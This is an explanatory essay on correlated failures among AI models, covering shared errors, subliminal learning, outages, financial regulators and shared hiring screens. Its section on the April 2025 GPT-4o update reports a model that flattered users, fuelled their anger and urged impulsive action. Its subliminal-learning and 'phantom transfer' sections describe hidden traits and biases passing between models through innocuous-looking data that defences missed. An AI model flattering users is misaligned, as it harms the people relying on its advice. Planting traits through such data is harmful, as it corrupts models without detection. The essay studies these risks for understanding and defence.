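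However, the best models are evidently not the most alike on every task and by every measure. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) compared models on 62 tasks, using a score called "fidelity deviation" instead of a count of wrong answers. The scores of the two best models, Claude and Gemini, had a correlation of only 0.12, while the weaker models' scores had an average correlation of 0.90. With 62 tasks, the true correlation for Claude and Gemini could plausibly be as high as 0.36, but that is still well below the 0.56 that Hossain and colleagues found.

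### What a change of supplier buys

The corn blight suggested that failures would depend on shared components rather than brands. The 2026 results support the part about brands. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) reports an error correlation of 0.53 between models from the same company and 0.46 between models from different companies on a mixture of standard tests. On a harder test, the correlations were 0.40 and 0.38. Hossain and colleagues found no gap between frontier judges from the same company and those from different companies.

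*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found none between model families either. In the study, small models made rough numerical estimates. The errors of different models had a correlation of 0.59, so 30 models were equivalent to only 1.65 independent ones. An audit found possible mistakes in 5.5 percent of the answer key, but removing those items changed the results little. Asking the same model again helped even less, because the errors in its repeated estimates had a correlation of 0.91.

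The part about components is harder to test, because developers of frontier models don't publish what their models have in common. The best direct support is still the extra agreement that Kim and colleagues found between open models with the same architecture.

Even a real fall in correlation may not buy much protection. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, consider two models that check whether claims are true. The danger is that both accept a false one. If the first model accepts a fraction *p*₁ of false claims and the second a fraction *p*₂, the chance that both accept the same false claim is

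$$p_1p_2 + r\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

The first term would remain even if the models were independent. Tests with 15 open-weight models used simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. Choosing the second model from another family cut *r* from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another type of classifier, *r* also fell, but the share that both accepted rose slightly, from 8.4 to 8.9 percent. The models' individual error rates varied so much that choosing a more accurate second model was better than choosing one from a different family.

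The beriberi case suggested that testers would struggle to find shared flaws from the models' answers alone. Gorbett and colleagues also found a partial solution to this problem. They gave the models pairs of opposite claims, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. If two models accept both claims, even a tester who knows no arithmetic can tell that both have accepted a falsehood. In the models' written answers, this check caught between 30 and 78 percent of the false claims that both had accepted. It missed the cases where both models accepted the false claim and rejected the true one. A gap in what all models have learned could easily produce such errors.

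Correlations between pairs of models also don't determine how often all the models fail at once. For example, three models might answer four equally common kinds of question. In one case, all three fail on the first kind, and each fails alone on a different one of the other three. In another case, a different pair fails on each of the first three kinds, and no model fails on the fourth. In both cases, each model is wrong half the time and each pair is wrong together a quarter of the time, so the correlation between any two models is zero. But all three fail together on a quarter of the questions in the first case and never in the second.

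Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on competition mathematics. Every model failed on 17 of the 330 problems, or 5.2 percent. A statistical model fitted to all the pairwise correlations predicted that they would all fail on only 2.3 percent. Because 17 is a small number, the true rate could be anywhere from 3 to 8 percent. Voting among the models or picking the best one for each question cannot solve a problem that all of them get wrong.

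### Training accurate models that err differently

Companies could try to make models that fail on different cases. *Monoculture Robust Learning*, a theoretical paper of November 2026 by Lee Cohen, Jon Kleinberg and Omer Reingold, examines how far this is possible with a single set of training data. Its examples are decisions such as loans, where an applicant can try several banks and needs only one approval. Suppose a model trained on a fresh sample of data has a 10 percent chance of wrongly rejecting a certain applicant. If three banks train their models on separate samples, the chance that all three reject her is 0.1 percent, compared with 10 percent if they use the same model.

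Whether the banks can do better with the same data depends on the source of the error. Training involves random choices, such as a neural network's starting values. If the applicant's rejection resulted from those choices, each bank can retrain its model on the same data with new random choices, and the three models will seldom all reject her.

The paper proves this for learning methods that are stable, meaning that with the random choices held fixed, a new sample of data rarely changes the decision about her. Let *q* be the chance of an error and *ρ* the chance that two samples lead to different decisions. For most samples, the chance that all *k* models fail is at most (2*q* + √*ρ*)^*k*. If *q* is 10 percent and *ρ* is 1 percent, the limit for three models is 2.7 percent, and it holds for at least nine samples in ten. Stability helps to produce variety because, if the data hardly affect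 the decision, the errors must come from the random choices, which each bank can make afresh.

Retraining does not help if the data lack the necessary information. Suppose that the applicant belongs to a small group of creditworthy people and nobody from that group is in the sample. Every model may then reject her, however many times the banks retrain. If the group makes up one in a thousand of the population, a random sample of a thousand people will miss it 37 percent of the time. Getting that risk below 1 percent takes a sample of about 4,600 people, and getting it below 0.01 percent takes about 9,200. *Monoculture Robust Learning* proves that in the worst case no learning method can avoid needing this extra data.

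When the banks can get enough data, the paper recommends giving each model its own share instead of training every model on all of it. This usually takes less data than making a learning method stable enough for the retraining approach. But if the total amount of data is fixed, each model trains on fewer examples and may be less accurate on its own.

Products can also fail together because they share a base model. Suppose that, on a certain case, half of all possible base models produce no errors, and the other half give each product built on them an independent 20 percent chance of error. Three products on separately chosen bases will all fail 0.1 percent of the time, and three products on the same base will all fail 0.4 percent of the time. Repeating only the fine-tuning generally can't fix a weakness that comes from the base.

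These theorems concern yes-or-no decisions with a known right answer, not chatbots that write free text. But in a small experiment relevant to the theorems, Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned the same Qwen model twice, changing only the random choices. The two versions' errors correlated at 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Adding the second version to a panel of judges raised the panel's effective number of judges by only 0.11.

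## Faults and outages that reach many AI users at once

Fine-tuned versions of one base model can share more than mistakes. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a model with a liking for owls could pass it on to another model through lists of numbers alone, an effect they called subliminal learning. It worked when the two models were copies of the same one and generally failed otherwise. The corn blight suggested that failures would follow shared components, and these experiments test fairly directly whether a shared base model is such a component.

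### Hidden traits and a shared base

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with open-weight models. They instructed one model, the teacher, to love a certain animal and then asked it to continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They discarded any reply that contained anything besides numbers and separators, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on 10,000 of the rest. The student never saw the instruction about the animal. To test whether it had still picked up the preference, they asked it 50 questions such as "What is your favorite animal?", 100 times each. In the test with Qwen and wolves, the share of answers that mentioned wolves rose from 9 percent to as much as 50 percent under Qwen's usual standing instruction. It reached 98 percent when the researchers trained and tested the student with a standing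 instruction that called it ChatGPT.

In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) studied how closely the teacher and student have to match. They used Pythia, a family of small open models, some of them closely matched. Some of these matched models started from the same random numbers but were trained on the text in a different order, while others were trained in the same order but started from different numbers. For comparison, the researchers trained control students on number sequences from a model without the preference, then measured how likely each student was to name the animal.

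| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median rise among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting numbers, different text order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting numbers, same text order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting numbers and text order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different families (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

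The last column leaves out students that failed to beat the controls, so it overstates the effect in the weaker pairings. Even so, the effect was many times larger between copies of the same model. The effect can also occur without a shared base. Among pairs with different starting numbers and text order, 5,010 students beat every control, including one that gained 61 points, and chance would rarely produce more than 586 such students.

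*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for why copies are so much more receptive. A model's internal activity takes the form of long lists of numbers as it processes text, and an instruction to love owls pushes that activity in a particular direction. The push makes the teacher talk about owls and also slightly changes the numbers it writes when it continues a sequence. A student learns to pick the same numbers by acquiring nearly the same push, so it also acquires the liking for owls. In a different model, the corresponding push has different side effects, so imitating the teacher's numbers does not produce a liking for owls. When Blank and colleagues cancelled the push while the teacher was writing its numbers, the students acquired almost none of the preference.

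A person inspecting the numbers would have little chance of spotting the problem. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with random draws that preserved only how often each number came up. These draws still passed on 40 to 92 percent of the effect in Pythia, but 5 to 36 percent in OLMo, another family of open models, so more of OLMo's signal must lie in the order of the numbers.

A shared base model is rather like the shared corn cytoplasm of 1970, which gave the fungus's toxin something to act on. Depending on their base models, the same data can change one model and leave another almost untouched. A company that fine-tunes a base model on text from another company's version of it could import that version's faults, even after checking every line. A flaw in the base model itself passes more directly to the models built on it.

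How often this happens outside the laboratory is much less clear. The wolf results came from LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that saves computation by training a small add-on instead of changing all of a model's numbers. The effect disappeared when Nief and colleagues changed all the numbers. It also nearly disappeared, at 13 percent, when they tested the student without the standing instruction used in its training, which identified it as Qwen. A liking for dolphins never transferred, and Llama 3.1 picked up no traits. Tang and colleagues did get a preference to transfer when they changed all of a small model's numbers, so the effect can occur without LoRA, but it seems fragile. The traits were also trivial, mostly favourite animals.

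A shared base matters less when the student generates its own text and learns from the probability the teacher gives to every possible next word, rather than copying the teacher's finished text. Developers increasingly train models this way. In Tang and colleagues' experiments with this method, a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings, and among the small Pythia models, sharing a base gave no consistent advantage. The signal was less hidden here because the teacher's probabilities included those for animal names. Removing those names sharply reduced the transfer and nearly eliminated it in one pairing of different-sized models. The method also requires access to the teacher's probabilities, which outsiders can get in full only from open-weight models.

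### An update that flattered users

A fault can also enter during fine-tuning, after the base model is finished, and still reach everyone who uses the product. This happened in April 2025 to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update made the model flatter people, endorse their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse.

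OpenAI fine-tunes its models partly by scoring their answers and making high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The update added a new score based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used newer data and its memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main score's influence, which had been limiting flattery, and that the user ratings probably added to the problem because people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer.

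The update did well in automated tests of behaviour, but none of those OpenAI required before a launch measured flattery. A small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company launched it because the other results were good. Giving the update to more users first might not have helped, since the trial measured approval and the fault was that the model was too flattering. Mori's test of the Japanese army's rice also measured the wrong things.

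OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted less than a week, whereas seed companies had to wait a growing season to replace much of the susceptible corn.

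Because OpenAI controlled the model centrally, the fault spread quickly but could also be fixed quickly. The fix depended on people noticing the flattery, which was fairly easy when millions of users could compare the new version with the previous week's. A subtler change, such as slightly worse advice about a rare illness, might have lasted for months. The rollback also could not undo decisions people had already made on the model's advice.

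### The same bad data in several companies' models

If several companies' models acquire the same fault separately, no single company can roll it back for all of them. Some attacks devised against one company's model also work on other companies' models, which is one sign that separately built models share weaknesses. Overlapping training data could cause these shared weaknesses even if the developers had no contact.

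Suppose a popular website gives the wrong dose for a rarely used medicine, and hundreds of other sites copy it. Developers who collect text from the web will all pick up some of those copies. If few pages give the right dose, every model may learn the wrong one, even though the models share no parameters. Fine-tuning may correct the error, but only if a developer's examples cover that medicine. Widely copied code with a security hole could spread in the same way, and programmers at rival companies would then get the same insecure suggestion from different assistants.

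Such a defect is visible in the text, unlike a hidden liking for owls. Training on overlapping text seems to do little to help models pass hidden traits to each other. Among OLMo models that were initialized differently, Tang and colleagues found a median rise of 3.4 points when teacher and student had learned from the same body of text and 2.5 points when they had not. Between copies of the same model, the median rise was 9.6 points.

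Fine-tuning data may be more dangerous. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) describes an experiment by Draganov and colleagues in which a dataset that taught models to answer concisely also passed a bias to models from different families. None of the defences they tried reliably detected the bias in the data. If several companies fine-tuned their models on such a dataset, buying from two of them would not protect a customer from the bias.

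Hacker and colleagues give an example from finance. Institutions whose models learned from similar data may react alike in a crisis, for instance by selling the same assets, and so amplify price swings. This is plausible, but they do not document a crash that happened this way. The error correlations show that different companies' models often go wrong together, but not how much of this is due to overlapping data.

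A shared fault also takes longer to fix than a fault in one product. A developer that discovers the wrong dose can correct its model within days, but its competitors' models will go on giving it until somebody tells those developers. But the competitors may use different filters and fine-tuning, and if even one model gives the right dose, the disagreement is a clue that something is wrong.

### When the service stops

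Outages stem more from the computers and networks that run models than from what the models learn. The best-documented outage began at 11:36 p.m. Pacific time on 9 June 2025. OpenAI reports that a routine daily update to its servers' operating system restarted a networking program, which conflicted with another program and erased the routes the servers used to send data. Many servers could no longer communicate, although the models on them were unharmed.

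At the worst point, about 35 percent of ChatGPT requests failed, as did about 25 percent of requests from products that use OpenAI's models through an API. Engineers had no quick way to restore the affected machines' connections, so they had to reinstall the software, and full recovery took about 15 hours. OpenAI then turned off automatic daily updates on these machines. The machines were like a uniform crop in that one ordinary event disabled many of them at once.

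People could switch to other chatbots that day. IBTimes UK's *While ChatGPT Falters, Claude and Gemini Gather Steam* reported half a million American searches for "ChatGPT Down" and a surge of interest in alternatives. Tom's Guide (2025) recommended DeepSeek, Claude and Gemini as substitutes. Neither article described the alternatives as overloaded. A person with a browser can change chatbots in a minute, but a company whose software sends requests to OpenAI can change as quickly only if it has already connected a second model and tested its answers.

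An outage may start at one of the AI company's suppliers. On 23 July 2026, OpenAI's services had more errors than usual for nearly seven hours because network maintenance had failed at one of its infrastructure providers (OpenAI, 2026). The services recovered, but the provider's automatic defences against floods of hostile traffic then disrupted them again. OpenAI's customers had no contract with this provider and may not have known that they depended on it.

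Six weeks later, on 3 September, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had trouble on the same morning. Outages are common, but Walker (2026) notes in *Widespread AI outage underway* that it is unusual for all three to go down at once. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) gives each company's explanation. Anthropic blamed an "infrastructure issue" for errors across several Claude models, which ended at 9:16 a.m. Pacific time. OpenAI reported a routing error that kept some users out of ChatGPT and its coding tool from about 7:43 to 8:17, and later a second period of errors. SpaceXAI, which develops Grok, said its Memphis computing centre had an outage, and some Grok services were down for about three and a half hours. Tiwari (2026), in *Global AI Blackout*, counts over 35,000 complaints about ChatGPT from the United States and 2,800 from India.

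SpaceXAI also apologised to its "impacted compute partners". Three months earlier, Constantin (2026) had reported in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* that Anthropic was paying $1.25 billion a month for the Memphis data centre. A failure there could have affected Claude as well as Grok. Neither company has confirmed this, and OpenAI's routing error may have been unrelated. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* leaves open whether the cause was coincidence or a dependency that outsiders can't see.

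A coincidence is more likely than it may seem. Suppose each of the three services has one three-hour incident a week. If incidents were equally likely at any hour, all three would overlap by chance about once in 20 years. If they all fell within the same 50 working hours each week, for instance because engineers change systems then and demand is high, all three would overlap about once in two years. The assumed rate is only an illustration, but the chance of an overlap depends heavily on when services tend to fail.

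It is also possible that users who left one service during the September outage overloaded another. IsDown's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026), an outage tracker's automated summary, reports that Claude returned "Overloaded" messages for about three hours. Claude's trouble started about an hour and a half before ChatGPT's, so users leaving ChatGPT can't have caused it. A service that loses some of its computers may also report overload with no more users than usual. Users moving from Claude and Grok might have contributed to ChatGPT's second period of errors, although nothing in the companies' statements supports this. For about half an hour, some customers who relied on Claude and kept ChatGPT as a reserve would have had neither.

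### Financial regulators and the few suppliers

Financial authorities have thought about this kind of dependence longer than most, because banks already relied on a few cloud companies. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) summarises their positions. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which monitors threats to the whole financial system, said that reliance on a few outside suppliers of models and computing infrastructure could be a source of systemic risk. The Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, reached similar conclusions. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority raised the same concern in January 2026, when it launched a long-term review of AI in retail finance.

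AI use was already widespread in British finance by November 2024, when the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority published a survey of financial firms. About three-quarters of the firms were using AI, and foundation models accounted for roughly a sixth of the uses. These figures don't measure how many important services would have stopped if one supplier had failed.

British regulators require a firm to identify its important services, decide how much disruption to each would be intolerable, and show that it could stay within that limit in a severe but plausible emergency. An AI model that supports such a service falls under these rules like any other technology. But a single bank can't see how many other banks depend on the same model, and it can do little about that shared dependence. For that reason, a 2023 law lets the Treasury designate "critical third parties", suppliers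 whose failure would threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. Regulators can supervise those suppliers directly, under rules they published in November 2024. Shelby reports that commentators expect major AI and cloud companies to be designated. The European Union has had a comparable oversight system since January 2025.

In May 2026 the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Treasury issued a joint statement on frontier AI and cyber security. It reinforced existing expectations that firms should oversee their suppliers, manage software weaknesses and be able to recover from attacks that use AI.

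Shelby's main criticism is that rules built around downtime miss a typical way for AI to fail. When a supplier changes a model for the worse, the model still answers promptly and in the right format, so a monitor that checks only for interruptions detects no problem. For example, such a monitor would have found nothing wrong with ChatGPT while OpenAI's flattering update was in place. Shelby proposes that firms also monitor the quality of answers and decide beforehand how far it can fall before the service counts as having failed.

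### Capital for a fleet of AI agents

In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) try to express this concern mathematically. Both work in the US Federal Reserve System, though the paper gives only their own views. They consider a fleet of AI agents, systems that take actions such as approving payments instead of only giving advice. For one agent, they multiply the probability of a harmful action by its severity and by how far the damage spreads. This follows how banks estimate the expected loss on a loan.

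A bank also holds capital, money that can absorb losses well above the expected level. In the simulation, the capital needed per agent falls from $2,245 to $153 as the fleet grows to 256 independent agents. When one agent has a bad day, the others usually don't, so a shared pool needs less money per agent. If the agents share a common factor, such as the same base model, the capital needed per agent stops falling sooner, because adding agents doesn't help on days when the shared model makes them all fail.

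The formula for averaging correlated estimates explains both results. Applied to the losses of *n* agents, its square root gives the standard deviation of the average loss per agent:

$$\sigma\sqrt{r + \frac{1-r}{n}}$$

With independent agents, *r* is zero and the expression becomes σ/√*n*, which is one-sixteenth of σ for 256 agents. If capital is proportional to the standard deviation, $2,245 for a single agent becomes about $140, close to the simulated $153.

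If the correlation is just 0.05, the capital per agent under the same assumption falls to about $740 for 16 agents, $570 for 64 and $520 for 256. It stays above $502 however many agents the bank adds. With 256 agents, even this weak correlation leaves more than three times as much risk per agent as independence would.

These results come from a model, not from observed losses. Nagaraj and Lee describe their numbers as illustrative and leave fitting them to real data as the main open problem. The floor follows from the mathematics, but its height depends on how often agents that share a base model cause losses together, which nobody has measured in a working bank.

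Nagaraj and Lee conclude that monitoring can't remove the floor, so regulators should limit shared dependence on any one base model before something goes wrong. Their claim about monitoring assumes that reviewers can't intercept an irreversible action before it takes effect. That may be realistic for a payment to a fraudster who moves the money on within seconds. It is less realistic for a large loan that a person has to sign, or for a fault like GPT-4o's, which OpenAI noticed and reversed. Their point about attackers is harder to answer. If a base model is equally hard to break whether ten agents or ten thousand depend on it, but the potential gain grows with the number of agents, a popular model attracts more effort from criminals.

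A bank would gain more by dividing its fleet between two base models if the models failed more independently. In the example with a correlation of 0.05, using two models with unrelated faults would lower the floor from $502 to $355. If their faults had a correlation of 0.5, a little below what Hossain and colleagues found for the errors of frontier models, the floor would fall only to $435.

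## Shared hiring screens: harm without any shock

Employers that share a screening algorithm can make slightly worse hires even when the algorithm works as designed and ranks candidates better than their own recruiters do. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved this with a simple model of hiring in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*. They start from the farming analogy, but the loss they describe can occur without a shock, such as a pathogen in a crop or a failure of the one base model that runs a bank's agents.

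In their model, all firms want the same candidates, but none can observe a candidate's true value, so each relies on a ranking that contains errors. A firm can use a ranking from its own recruiter, whose errors are unrelated to those of other firms, or a more accurate one from a vendor that gives every customer the same list. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available on its list.

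### Two firms and three candidates

Suppose two firms each have one job, and three candidates, Ana, Ben and Cal, are worth 10, 6 and 0 to either firm. The correct ranking is the most likely, and each pair of candidates in the wrong order multiplies a ranking's probability by a number *q*, so a smaller *q* means more accurate rankings. For the recruiters *q* is 0.5, and for the algorithm it is 0.455.

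For a recruiter, the six possible rankings have weights of 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.125, which add up to 2.625. Ana comes first in the correct ranking and in one of those with a single misordered pair, so her chance of coming first is 1.5/2.625, or 4/7. Ben's chance is 2/7 and Cal's is 1/7. The average value of the first firm's hire is therefore

$$10 \times \tfrac{4}{7} + 6 \times \tfrac{2}{7} \approx 7.43$$

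The average value of the second firm's hire depends on whom the first firm hired. If the first firm hired Ana, the second firm's recruiter correctly prefers Ben to Cal two times in three, for an average of 4. The average is 7.62 if the first firm hired Ben and 8.67 if it hired Cal. Weighting these three figures by the chances of each case (4/7, 2/7 and 1/7) gives 5.70. Adding the first firm's average of 7.43 gives 13.13 for the two hires together.

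If both firms use the algorithm, they hire the top two people on one list. Their total is 16, the value of all three candidates, minus the average value of whoever comes last. The algorithm puts Ana last 12.5 percent of the time and Ben last 27.4 percent of the time:

$$16 - 10 \times 0.125 - 6 \times 0.274 \approx 13.11$$

The more accurate ranking thus produces a slightly worse pair of hires. Even so, neither firm gains by giving it up, as one firm's average result in each situation shows:

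| | Rival uses its recruiter | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its recruiter | 6.565 | 6.500 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 6.761 | 6.556 |

A firm is better off with the algorithm whatever its rival does. But when both firms use it, each ends up with 6.556 instead of the 6.565 it would have had with its own recruiters. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road can lengthen every driver's journey.

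The cause is a trade-off between accuracy and independence. If the firms had two independent rankings, each as accurate as the algorithm, their hires would be worth 13.39. The algorithm's extra accuracy adds 0.26 to the recruiters' total, but sharing one list subtracts 0.28. If the first firm's recruiter underrates Ana, the second firm's recruiter may still spot her, whereas a second firm using the same list repeats the first firm's mistake. Ana misses both jobs 11.6 percent of the time when the firms use recruiters and 12.5 percent of the time when they share the algorithm.

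### How small the loss is

The loss in this example is 0.13 percent of the total. That figure may understate the loss, since two candidates picked at random would already be worth 10.67 on average. But even as a share of what the recruiters add over random choice, the loss is only 0.7 percent.

The example also works only if *q* is between about 0.452 and 0.468. In that range, both firms adopt an algorithm that leaves them worse off, and the loss is never more than 0.7 percent of the total. If *q* is lower, the algorithm is accurate enough that sharing it improves the hires. If *q* is higher, up to about 0.5, a firm whose rival uses the algorithm does better with its own recruiter, so the two firms won't both adopt it.

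The losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's own examples are also mostly small. With three firms and four candidates, each firm's average result was 0.551 with the shared algorithm and 0.552 with human judgement. In another case the loss was about 4 percent, but of a small total, because the candidates' values were spread evenly around zero. They can also construct cases in which sharing an algorithm turns a positive total into a negative one. But under one standard model of ranking errors, sharing has no effect, and under some conditions a firm does better with its rival's ranking than with an independent one of equal accuracy.

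The 2021 paper left open how large the loss could get. In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) set a limit for candidates whose value is never negative. (This is Robert Kleinberg; the 2021 paper is by Jon Kleinberg.) For any number of firms and rankings, the best possible total value of the hires is at most twice what the firms achieve when each acts in its own interest. This is the worst case, and typical losses may be far smaller. However, the proof requires that a ranking be more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than the wrong one. An algorithm that systematically underrates some group breaks that assumption, and the possible loss then grows with the bias.

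A loss of a fraction of a percent would be very hard to detect in real hiring, because nobody knows how rejected applicants would have performed. Kleinberg and Raghavan point out that such a loss could persist because no sudden failure draws attention to it. But a loss that small also gives employers little reason to give up a better tool.

### Applicants whom every employer rejects

A shared algorithm could matter much more to an individual applicant. If it underrates her and every employer uses it, applying elsewhere won't help. In 2022, *Picking on the Same Person* introduced a measure of this problem that divides the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems failed independently. When three employers each reject half of all applicants, 12.5 percent would be rejected by all three if the decisions were independent. If 25 percent are, the measure is 2.

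In experiments on three standard datasets, training systems on the same data reliably raised this measure. Building them on the same base model had mixed effects that depended on how researchers adapted the model. Training only a simple classifier on top of it made outcomes more alike than fine-tuning did. The first result fits the prediction about shared components drawn from the corn blight, and the second fits the prediction drawn from pellagra that processing matters. In 2023 Connor Toups and colleagues extended the work to commercial systems that classify text, images and speech. They found cases that every available system got wrong, and when one system improved, most of its gains were on cases that another system already got right.

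Kim and colleagues simulated hiring with real résumés and job descriptions. Twenty language models from five companies scored 60 résumés, and each simulated firm interviewed the quarter of applicants its model scored highest. When 20 firms used models drawn at random, about 20 percent of applicants got no interviews. If the firms had picked applicants at random, the figure would have been 0.75 to the power of 20, or 0.3 percent.

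The gap may be less alarming than it looks, because random choice is a poor standard for a recruiter. If twenty firms had the same requirements and judged applicants perfectly, they would all interview the same quarter of applicants and reject the other 75 percent. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that rejection by every firm may be acceptable for applicants who are clearly a bad fit.

A fairer baseline is a group of competent recruiters who work independently and make mistakes. Suppose each recruiter's score is the applicant's true merit plus an error unrelated to the other recruiters' errors. If merit and error follow bell curves with the same spread, any two recruiters' scores have a correlation of 0.5. If 20 recruiters each interview their top quarter, about 21 percent of applicants get no interview. Real recruiters may agree more or less than this, but a figure of 20 percent can arise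 without any shared flaw. To show harm from shared models, researchers would need to find good applicants among those whom every model rejects.

The simulation is more useful for judging how much variety among models can help. When all 20 firms used one model for the same job, 75 percent of applicants got no interview, compared with about 20 percent when the firms drew from 20 models. Limiting the firms to one company's models, or to each company's latest model, raised the 20 percent figure somewhat, but much less than using a single model did.

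### Four million real applications

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence from a working system, using records from pymetrics, a company that screened job applicants for employers. The records run from December 2018 to December 2022 and cover 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 156 employers.

Applicants played 12 or 16 online games meant to measure traits such as planning ability and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees from those of random people in its database. On average, the model did not recommend 42 percent of applicants. The researchers treat this as a rejection because employers with thousands of applications were unlikely to look beyond the recommended applicants.

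Of those who applied to four positions, 10 percent got no recommendation. If each position had independently rejected 42 percent of its applicants, the figure would have been about 3 percent. Of those who applied to ten, 4 percent got none, compared with 0.02 percent by the same rough calculation. Only 522 people applied to exactly ten positions, so 4 percent is about 21 people, but at every number of applications, more people got no recommendation than independent rejections would produce. The researchers' baseline, which uses each position's actual rejection rate, leads to the same conclusion.

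Although 42 models served more than one employer, hardly any of these people applied to two employers that shared one. Applications were more often linked by the applicant's own game results. Twelve of the games were the same for every position, and pymetrics reused an applicant's results for 330 days. Someone who played badly because of a cold could be judged on those results by several employers over most of a year, even if every employer had its own model. Letting people replay the games sooner would address that problem, but adding more models would not.

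Bommasani and colleagues couldn't measure how good the applicants were, so they can't say how many of these rejections were mistakes. They compared their results with an experiment in which economists had sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American firms. Rejections in that experiment clustered no more than chance would predict, so the researchers suggest that the clustering at pymetrics may be distinctive to centralised screening.

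This comparison has a serious weakness because the economists designed their fictitious applicants to be equally appealing, apart from traits such as race and age that the experiment was meant to test. Independent recruiters agree mainly because some applicants are better than others, and this design removes that reason. The experiment therefore can't show how often ordinary recruiters would all turn down the same real person.

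A further test suggests that the system does not shut any applicant out completely. The researchers had pymetrics run 939 randomly chosen applicants through 495 of its models, and every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 of them. Real applicants don't apply for 495 jobs, however. When the researchers limited each person to positions connected to their real choices through shared applicants, it took 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected by all of them below 0.1 percent, compared with 10 if the models had judged independently. A recommendation still gave an applicant only a chance of attention from a recruiter.

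The study also found racial disparities that did not appear in the vendor's overall figures. American guidelines treat a group's pass rate as a warning sign if it is less than 80 percent of the most successful group's and the difference is statistically significant. When all positions were combined, no racial group's pass rate would have been flagged. When each position was examined separately, Black applicants' pass rate would have been flagged in 10.6 percent of positions, which received about 26 percent of Black applicants' applications. An audit of a shared vendor can therefore miss disparities by averaging across employers, though these figures don't show that sharing a vendor caused them.

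Models trained on games may behave differently from the language models that many employers now use to read résumés. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) write that many organisations use general-purpose models without adapting them to the task, and that few studies have measured whether these models choose the right people. One obstacle is the lack of a large set of résumés that has a known correct ranking and was not in the models' training data. Without one, researchers can count the applicants whom every model rejects but can't tell which of them deserved an interview.

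### Why applicants may gain from a shared screen

Counting rejections also ignores that employers have jobs to fill. Peng and Garg (2023), in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, argue that if the number of jobs is fixed, a shared algorithm changes who gets a job and where, but not how many people go without one. A firm whose preferred candidates accept other offers lowers its standards and hires someone else.

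Suppose two firms have 50 jobs each, and 200 applicants are evenly split over which firm they prefer. With a shared score, the top 100 applicants get offers from both firms, and each takes the one she prefers. If the firms' scores are instead unrelated, each firm has to make about 59 offers to fill its 50 jobs, because about 17 people get offers from both. The firms still hire 100 people, but only about 59 of them get their first choice. On average, applicants gain from a shared screen because those who get one offer tend to get several and can choose among them.

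The gain doesn't go to everyone. A strong applicant whom the shared algorithm underrates may end up with nothing, whereas many independent firms would give her many chances at a good score. For the same reason, firms hire better people when they judge independently. In Peng and Garg's example, Alice is a better candidate than Bob, but any one firm has a 25 percent chance of scoring Bob higher. Alice's highest score decides whether she gets a job, and the chance that Bob's highest score beats it shrinks towards zero as the number of firms grows. This holds only if very large scoring errors are rare. Otherwise, a high score from one of many firms may be mostly luck.

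Independent screening also favors people who can apply to many firms, since each application gets a new score. In Kim and colleagues' simulation, applying to 30 firms instead of one made an applicant about seven times as likely to get a job when firms ranked people at random, but only about twice as likely when all the firms used one model.

The same simulation supported the prediction about applicants, who on average got jobs they liked better when every firm used the same model. The results for employers were less clear. Using a single randomly chosen model led to the worst hires of any arrangement with language models, as the theory predicts. But using each AI company's latest model led to the best hires, even though those models agreed with one another more than a random selection did. Accuracy mattered more than variety in that comparison, which used human ratings of just 30 applicants.

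All of this assumes that firms can adjust smoothly when a candidate turns them down, but they may waste time pursuing the same few people. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) examines this congestion and finds that results can improve greatly if firms account for competition from other firms instead of working down the algorithm's list.

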